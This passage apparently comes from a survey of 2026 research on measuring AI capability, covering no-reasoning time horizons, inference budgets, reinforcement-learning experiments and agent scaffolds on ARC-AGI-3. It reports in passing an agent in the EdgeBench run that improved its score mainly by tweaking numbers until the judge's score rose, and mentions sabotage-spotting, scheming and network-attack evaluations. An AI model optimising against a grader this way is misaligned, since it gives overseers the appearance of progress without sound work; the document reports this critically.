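Sinha and colleagues measured length in steps. No-reasoning time horizons use human working time instead, which allows comparisons across many kinds of problem. To estimate a model's horizon, researchers make it immediately answer problems of different lengths, fit a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate as the problems get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

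The broadest such collection is Think Fast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post, used 37 of its benchmarks. In 31 of them the model answers with a single token, and in the other six it writes a longer answer without any working. The benchmarks include school exams, competition maths, chess puzzles, sudoku, predicting a program's output, decoding hidden messages and spotting sabotage by another AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes on the single-token benchmarks. The researchers' best guess for GPT-6 Astra was 15 to 40 minutes.

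The Astra figure depends heavily on assumed scores. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, including some of the longer ones. When a model gets nearly everything right regardless of length, the fitted curve is almost flat and crosses 50% far beyond the data. The direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all ten. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of roughly 8 minutes to an hour.

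One commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict those zeros, so other evidence must justify them. The researchers replied that the curve provides little information when the tasks are saturated, and that Astra already fails most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which take people only minutes, so it would be very surprising if it could do a 32-hour problem in its head. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many such benchmarks to add. The median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of the imaginary tasks. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes Astra's best results. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using only maths.

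The horizon for 80% success is much shorter and less sensitive to the assumption. It was about one minute on the real single-token benchmarks and a minute and a half with the imaginary ones. Astra can immediately answer some problems that take a person half an hour, but it isn't reliable on problems that long.

GPT-5.5's estimate is uncertain too, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. This interval contains Astra's entire interval, so the two time horizons alone don't prove a jump in capability. Scores on the same questions are better evidence because comparing them requires no assumption about hypothetical tasks.

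| Benchmark, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns, as text) | 1% | 55% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (an easier version) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Writing command-line instructions | 88% | 87% |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy rose from almost zero to more than half, a capability jump without written reasoning or tools. Differences in the set-up probably don't account for this. The researchers used a new system prompt to tell Astra to reply from immediate recall, and they took one answer per question instead of eight. They also had to run Astra on its low reasoning setting, but it produced no hidden reasoning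 tokens.

Using data up to April 2026, Think Fast gave a median forecast that no-reasoning horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra had probably passed 7 minutes by September 2026, sooner than forecast.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had earlier measured the same kind of horizon on easy maths problems. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes and found the horizon doubling every nine months. At that pace, growing from 3 minutes to 15–40 minutes would take about two to three years. The human times were rough, because Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical entrant to a US maths competition would need.

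With reasoning and tools, leading agents complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Most of that length must come from reasoning and tools, since even Astra is unlikely to get past an hour without them. METR (2026) also finds that full time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, about twice as fast as Redwood's figure for no-reasoning horizons. But dividing one horizon by the other doesn't give the share due to reasoning, because the two test suites contain different kinds of tasks. METR's are mostly software jobs in which the agent has to open files and run programs, which no model could do in one pass, however capable. Think Fast consists of questions that can be answered immediately. A model's no-reasoning horizon could be shorter than its full horizon simply because of this difference in tasks.

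Better single-pass skill also helps with chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that can do 15 minutes of human work in one pass can take larger steps in its chain of thought, so it needs fewer of them. Part of what looks like better reasoning in a new model may come from better individual steps.

### Larger token budgets

Most real uses fall between an instant answer and unlimited reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how scores change as a model gets more tokens to work with. Its main experiment ran six models on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in early 2026.

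Each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary written by the model. The model could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs it learned whether each submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
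|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (codebase work) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Some rows test extra compute better than others. HealthBench scores barely changed with 625 times the usual budget, which is good evidence that more tokens don't help there, at least in this set-up. SWE-Bench Pro got less than twice its usual budget. Its small gain shows that the usual budget is already generous, but it isn't evidence about whether software work needs long runs. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its gain amounts to about one and a half problems per model.

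Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from extra guesses. A run counted as successful if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. The gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether it was correct and 8.3 when it wasn't told. Outside a test, someone has to choose one of the submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept correct fixes once they found them.

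The budget in this study also covers more than the length of a chain of thought. Each call to the model had the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, but a larger budget let the model keep working for longer. On three of the five benchmarks, that work included running commands and reading the results. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which had no tools, come closer to measuring reasoning alone, and they gave opposite results.

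To see what newer models did with the tokens, McFadyen and colleagues split progress into parts that largely correspond to capability jumps and skill gains. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solved in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. *Reliability* is how often it solved the tasks within its reach. Later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of hacking challenges, the extra reach was mainly on harder tasks. Tokens used per solved task fell less consistently.

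More tokens didn't make up for a lack of skill. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network, scored by progress through 32 steps, and each model could spend up to 100 million tokens on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress before it reached the limit, apparently because it lacked the skills to continue. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the attack. The three models released between them were still making progress when their tokens ran out.

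Comparing models at a single small token budget can therefore hide a capability jump. If an old model is stuck and a new one would succeed after another five million tokens, stopping both early makes them look equally capable. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do, and recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets.

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared several models at different token limits and found that a model that led at a low limit could fall behind at a higher one. It also looked for overthinking, where a model gets a question wrong after more reasoning that it would have got right with less. This depended mostly on the model and much less on the question. The effect of longer reasoning on scores therefore varies from model to model.

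### Where extra reasoning helps little

A bigger reasoning budget makes little difference on HealthBench or on simple questions about pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests such picture questions in a benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people, some text and some with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each starting question had to be easy to explain, be embarrassing to get wrong, and trip up at least one of five recent models in four tries.

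The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to get all four variants right on four attempts each, and the same five models passed an average of only 85.8% of families.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), Faisal reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have passed only about 70% of families. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular questions, where another attempt often fails too.

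About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning helped far less on the visual questions than on text and symbols, probably because a model reasons in words about what it has already taken from the image. If it has missed a mug, reasoning for longer won't reveal it. A tool that enlarged part of the picture might, but the test allowed no web search or code.

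Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that models get wrong, so the 73% does not estimate how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. Human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. The important result here is that, within the test, the same models with the same extra reasoning gained a good deal on text and much less on images.

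### Is it the length that helps?

Outside such experiments, the correlation between reasoning length and success is hard to interpret. Models tend to write more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often, so longer reasoning can be correlated with failure even when the extra reasoning helps. New models often write longer chains of reasoning than their predecessors and also take better steps, so their higher success rate may not be due to length at all.

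Adding text with no useful content to a prompt tests the effect of length alone. Redwood Research gave models questions that require two or three facts in succession, such as finding a book's author and then that author's birthplace, and made them answer immediately. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-fact questions and from 18% to 34% on three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on two-fact questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-fact questions.

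*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that 500 filler numbers also raised Astra's score by about 12 points on competition maths and about 4 points on a hashing task, where it had started at 20%. They made no difference on several benchmarks, mostly because Astra was already near 100%. On a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, even ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

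Filler gives the model more room to compute in parallel, so length alone causes some improvement. The row of dots in the earlier prompting experiment didn't help, so newer models may have learned to use this room. The improvement from length seems small compared with what written reasoning can do, which raised the number of additions a model could handle from fewer than four to over a hundred, though no one compared filler with real reasoning on that task.

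In another test, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs scored 61% at the full budget, against 42% for the single run. So on those questions, much of the benefit of more tokens comes from having more attempts, and a long chain of reasoning isn't essential. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only when the total was several million tokens. Below that, each short run ended too early to make progress. Even at the full budget, some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. The length of a single run matters for this kind of work because later steps build on earlier ones.

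Sinha and colleagues found a similar result for sums. Writing out the working enormously increased the number of additions models could do, while taking a majority vote over many answers increased it only slightly.

The reason thinking stops self-conditioning is less settled, and Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns. The second explanation fits the transcripts, in which the thinking models didn't refer back to their previous answers. It also fits another experiment, in which removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think. A scaffold that hides old mistakes could apparently provide some of the same protection without longer reasoning.

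Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop its accuracy from falling as the researchers put more errors into the history, even when they wrote matching chains of thought for the false answers. When they deleted the old chains, the model stopped writing new ones. The Qwen3 thinking models kept reasoning after their old chains were deleted, because reinforcement learning had trained them to.

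## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes better use of those it already had.

### How the training works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a detailed account of the method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in answering questions. Each training step went as follows:

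1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and logic.
2. A program checked every attempt against a known answer or a set of tests. Attempts also earned some reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer.
3. The program compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same question.
4. Training adjusted the weights to make above-average attempts likelier and below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

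In the third stage, the program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

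Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult US maths competition for school students, the average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem brought the score to 86.7%.

The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't favour length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Both length and performance jumped, apparently because the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

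### Refining or extending

Because this method can only reinforce what the model has already produced, it's unclear how it could teach the model anything new. The base model already got about one in six AIME attempts right. Training may have only *refined* the model, so that it reliably finds answers it could already reach by luck. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, training has *extended* it.

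Single-attempt scores can't distinguish the two, so researchers compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Here is an invented benchmark of ten problems, with the chance of solving each one in a single attempt:

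| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Four easy ones | 50% | 95% |
| Three hard ones | 2% | 40% |
| One hard one | 2% | 0% |
| Two very hard ones | 0% | 0% |
| **Average pass@1** | **21%** | **50%** |
| **Average pass@256** | **80%** | **70%** |

Training has more than doubled the single-attempt score, yet the trained model can solve one problem fewer.

Researchers don't know *p* in a real experiment, so they estimate pass@*k* by making *n* attempts and counting the *c* correct ones. The estimate is the probability that *k* attempts chosen at random from the *n* include at least one correct attempt. This equals 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, with one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

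No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem, so "never solves" means only "never solves within this many attempts". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

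### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models and their reinforcement-learning-trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems. The maths models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

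They also followed one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score, since a maths answer is often just a number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts on problems that the models rarely got right. In a set of school maths questions, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in coding, where it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

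A smaller experiment gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve each of the 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain in the main training run came from putting answers in the required format, although a longer run also modestly improved reasoning.

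Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. So a small model can learn new ways to solve problems, though the reinforcement learning in their experiments didn't teach it any.

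### Does longer training help?

One reply is that these training runs were too short and used familiar kinds of problem. ProRL, a 2025 project from NVIDIA, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its developers argued that training this long can extend a model's abilities, especially in areas the base model knows less well.

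Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, tested the released ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model didn't, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Luck in finding rare answers would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain this imbalance.

The results for single tasks varied more:

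- **Hard graph colouring:** ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- **Leg counting:** ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- **Three other puzzle types:** ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Only the last group supports ProRL's argument, though its gains may be real. The comparison is also strict, because ProRL's "base" model was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The experiment therefore measures what further reinforcement learning adds to a model that has already benefited from it indirectly.

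ProRL's scores levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL*, a follow-up by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), restarted progress by raising the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512. More attempts are more likely to include a success that training can reinforce. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. However, the maths score rose only from 61.7 to 63.0 after 174 hours of extra training, and on some benchmarks neither number of attempts helped consistently. These are also single-attempt scores, so they show that the plateau wasn't final but not that the model had gained abilities that its base model lacked.

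### Combining known skills

Another reply is that most benchmarks give a model little incentive to learn anything new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task where they could control which skills the model already had. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "tihess" gives "tihes" and then "sehit".

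Researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, without showing the definitions, and tested the model on combinations of functions that hadn't been used in this second stage. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on three-function problems, and to about 15% on four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone left three-function accuracy near zero.

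The gap also widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On five-function problems, the trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, which the starting model could often solve with enough tries, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it usually does. Yuan and colleagues argue that averaging results from easy and hard problems can hide new abilities that training added.

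Reinforcement learning did much better here than rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's correct attempts and trains it to copy them. Models trained with rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems never scored above 2.6% on three-function problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers an explanation from a similar artificial task. In that task, rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, whereas reinforcement learning first strengthened the basic operations and then joined valid ones into reusable procedures.

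The biggest weakness of the string experiment is its artificial starting point. In more than half of its answers to three-function problems before the second stage, the model ignored how the functions were combined. The heavy training on single functions it had just received may have suppressed the original Llama's ability to follow nested instructions, in which case reinforcement learning partly restored an old skill.

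Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a model must learn before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains, but not at all if it had seen only the parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Warm-up training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

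These results are consistent if the deciding factor is whether any of a model's attempts succeed. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve. The other models started with longer chains, so they probably had almost no successes to reinforce.

Some evidence comes from tasks that don't involve strings. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked ordinary verifiable problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The models could already solve many of these chains, so training improved an existing skill. The result from Abdulsalam and colleagues comes closer to showing a new ability. After training, Qwen3-4B could find certain compressed solutions to logic-circuit problems within 16 attempts,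 while its starting version rarely found them in 1,024. But the starting version might still have been able to solve the same problems in a longer way.

### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might be what their training lacked. Some tasks are impossible without such interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent with a search tool must first look up who the director is, then search for that person's nationality. Repeated attempts limited to one search each will fail unless the model already knows or guesses the answer.

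Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on search questions. They measured pass@(*k*, *T*), the share of questions an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts of up to *T* rounds of interaction each. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 two-stage search questions and the base agent solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent failed, and failed one that the base agent solved. The gap grew as they allowed more attempts.

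Zhai and colleagues call the expansion substantial, but six changed questions are very few. On 100 maths problems that the training hadn't covered, the same model gained three and lost three, so six answers can change without any overall improvement. The other search questions, where the two lookups don't depend on each other, make the evidence somewhat stronger. The agent also gained five and lost one on those, for a total of ten gained and two lost.

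The most informative agent experiment is from November 2026. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained models on four kinds of task and varied how many turns they could take. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, with success on any of eight attempts:

| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
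|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid without falling into holes | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Coding with test feedback | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training helped on every task when the agent had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. If training had improved the agent's individual actions, it should have helped in both cases.

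To test this, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations and scored their next action. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the action, the trained model chose better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of grid situations. After the coding mistakes, it finished 38.5% of tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. In terms of the earlier formula, training seems to have raised the share of errors that the agent repairs, but improved per-step accuracy little or not at all.

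*OpenForgeRL* (2026) found similar results when it compared 100 transcripts from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after. The trained agent more often reread what it had written to check it. It also recovered from failed commands more often, though recovery was still its weakest skill.

Zhu and colleagues found that the trained models kept their lead over the base models as the number of attempts grew. They suggest this is because each of the trained model's actions is fairly ordinary for the base model, but a whole successful run of them is extremely unlikely. The probability of complete runs differed hugely between the two models. Part of that difference may come from style, though, because the probability of a complete run includes the reasoning text, while the probability of a single action doesn't. The base model might also succeed through a different sequence of actions.

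Long tasks also make the training harder. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trained agents to operate ordinary computer programs, with a single reward for each attempt of up to 50 steps. The researchers kept only the 74 of 172 training tasks that the agent solved between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent still couldn't learn to use the harder tools, because it never made a successful call to them that could earn a reward. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) also notes that models with little prior knowledge of tools often fail to benefit from reinforcement learning.

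On balance, the 2026 agent studies therefore suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what small models are able to do, by modest amounts. The gains seem to come mostly from recovering better from errors and using information better, and training still seems to depend on the base model making some progress on its own. None of these comparisons involves a frontier model, and the companies that build those use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

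### When the distinction matters

On long tasks, whether training seems to refine a model's abilities or extend them depends partly on the length of the task. In the earlier example, per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, with no repairs. The old model succeeds on 0.7% of attempts at a 500-step job, so its pass@256 is about 81%. By that measure, the job was already within its reach and training only refined its abilities. On a 1,000-step job, the old model's pass@256 is about 1%, while the new model succeeds on 37% of single attempts, so the same training seems to have extended its abilities. Both cases are capability jumps, because the new model can finish work that the old one almost never finished in one run.

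A single rare insight can have the same effect. Suppose a model gets one step of a 500-step job right once in 10,000 attempts and never fails at the others. Someone would have to run the whole job 10,000 times for a 63% chance of at least one success, and would then need to recognise it. If training raises the success rate on that step to 50%, half of all runs succeed, and the model becomes usable for a job it could previously complete only in principle.

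The exception is when a program can check the hard step separately. The agent can then retry only that step, and 10,000 short attempts may be practical. This is realistic for a formal proof or a function with good tests. When checking takes little compute, the base model's wider coverage can be more useful than the trained model's reliability. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts per question, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%.

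The dispute also matters for how far reinforcement learning can improve a model. If it only refines abilities the base model already has, gains should slow as the trained model's single-attempt score approaches the score the base model can reach with many attempts. Further progress would then need better base models or distillation from stronger models. But the limit can rise during training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost never include a success. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to one in 50, about 28% of such groups will include a success, which training can then reinforce.

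## Experiments on tools, planning and the software around the model

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but researchers can sometimes make a very large difference to its performance by changing only the tools, the memory or another part of the scaffold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of puzzle games without instructions, in a plain scaffold that treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% in a scaffold that used OpenAI's own memory features. Both results come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test.

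The parts of a scaffold are easier to see in one long job than in a puzzle game.

### One agent's twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes in detail a 12-hour run by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The goal was to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational waves detected, using measurements from the Hanford and Livingston detectors. For each detector, the agent had to produce the shape of the wave and a chart of its frequencies. It also had to produce curves showing how fast the two merging black holes moved and how far apart they were. It could run code but had no internet access. Whenever it submitted its files, a separate judging program scored each part out of 100.

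The agent began by writing a rough program that produced all five files. It used one tool call to run the program and another to submit the files, which scored 42.8 out of 100. The part about the black holes' motion, which carried 30% of the marks, scored only about 51. The agent revised its plan, replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, and submitted again to check the change. The motion score rose to 64 and the total to 47.1.

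It repeated this loop throughout the run. When direct fixes to the wave shapes didn't work, it broke the error into smaller problems, such as lining up the two detectors, and worked on those separately. Between the fourth and fifth hours it concentrated on the masses of the black holes, using 17 submissions to raise the motion score to 89, which added about 7 points to the total. It then left that part alone and corrected the Hanford wave shape, raising its score from 47 to 95. The run ended with a score of 67.0.

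Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more. The agent made much of the improvement by adjusting numbers until the judge's score went up. Both frequency charts still scored below 45 at the end, so the agent hadn't built the coherent analysis a physicist would want.

In this run, the agent planned whenever it chose what to work on next. For memory, it relied on its files, which held the best version so far, and on the text of the run, which recorded what it had tried. Twelve hours of text won't fit in the context window, so the researchers had Codex summarise the older part whenever the total reached about 256,000 tokens, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

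Some scaffolds add sub-agents, which are extra runs of the model with their own text and a narrower job. A sub-agent might read fifty files to find one function and report back in a sentence, which keeps the contents of those files out of the main agent's text. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Claude Code as a simple loop that can start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. The version of Codex that METR tested was closer to a single loop.

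### ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games. The player gets no rules and no stated goal, so it has to experiment to learn what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win over several levels. People with no training have solved every game. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

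The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Each level's score is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. So Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it finished, and part of any increase may come from using fewer actions on levels the model could already complete.

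ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
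|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because the runs with the better memory cost less at every setting ($17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort).

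Reasoning effort made a big difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. A model that has lost its earlier thinking has to work out much of the game again on each move, so longer thinking probably replaces some of what it lost. However, low reasoning effort did worse than no reasoning.

The bottom row also suggests that the second harness preserved more than private reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little of it to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain probably came from better handling of the long record of past moves.

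OpenAI had met the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest moves disappeared once the text passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

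In one of those games, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The agent's capability on that game jumped without any change to the model's weights. But ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so for people using the model there, the higher score mostly corrected an earlier underestimate.

The model also mattered a great deal. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, on games outside the public set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, all within five months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to compare because ARC Prize's connection to OpenAI's model may have lacked memory features that its connection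 to Anthropic's model already had. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the dispute.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Its co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rules out software built for the test. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported.

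By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't give the harness used for each score, so these models might do much worse with only their notes.

### Search and code on expert questions

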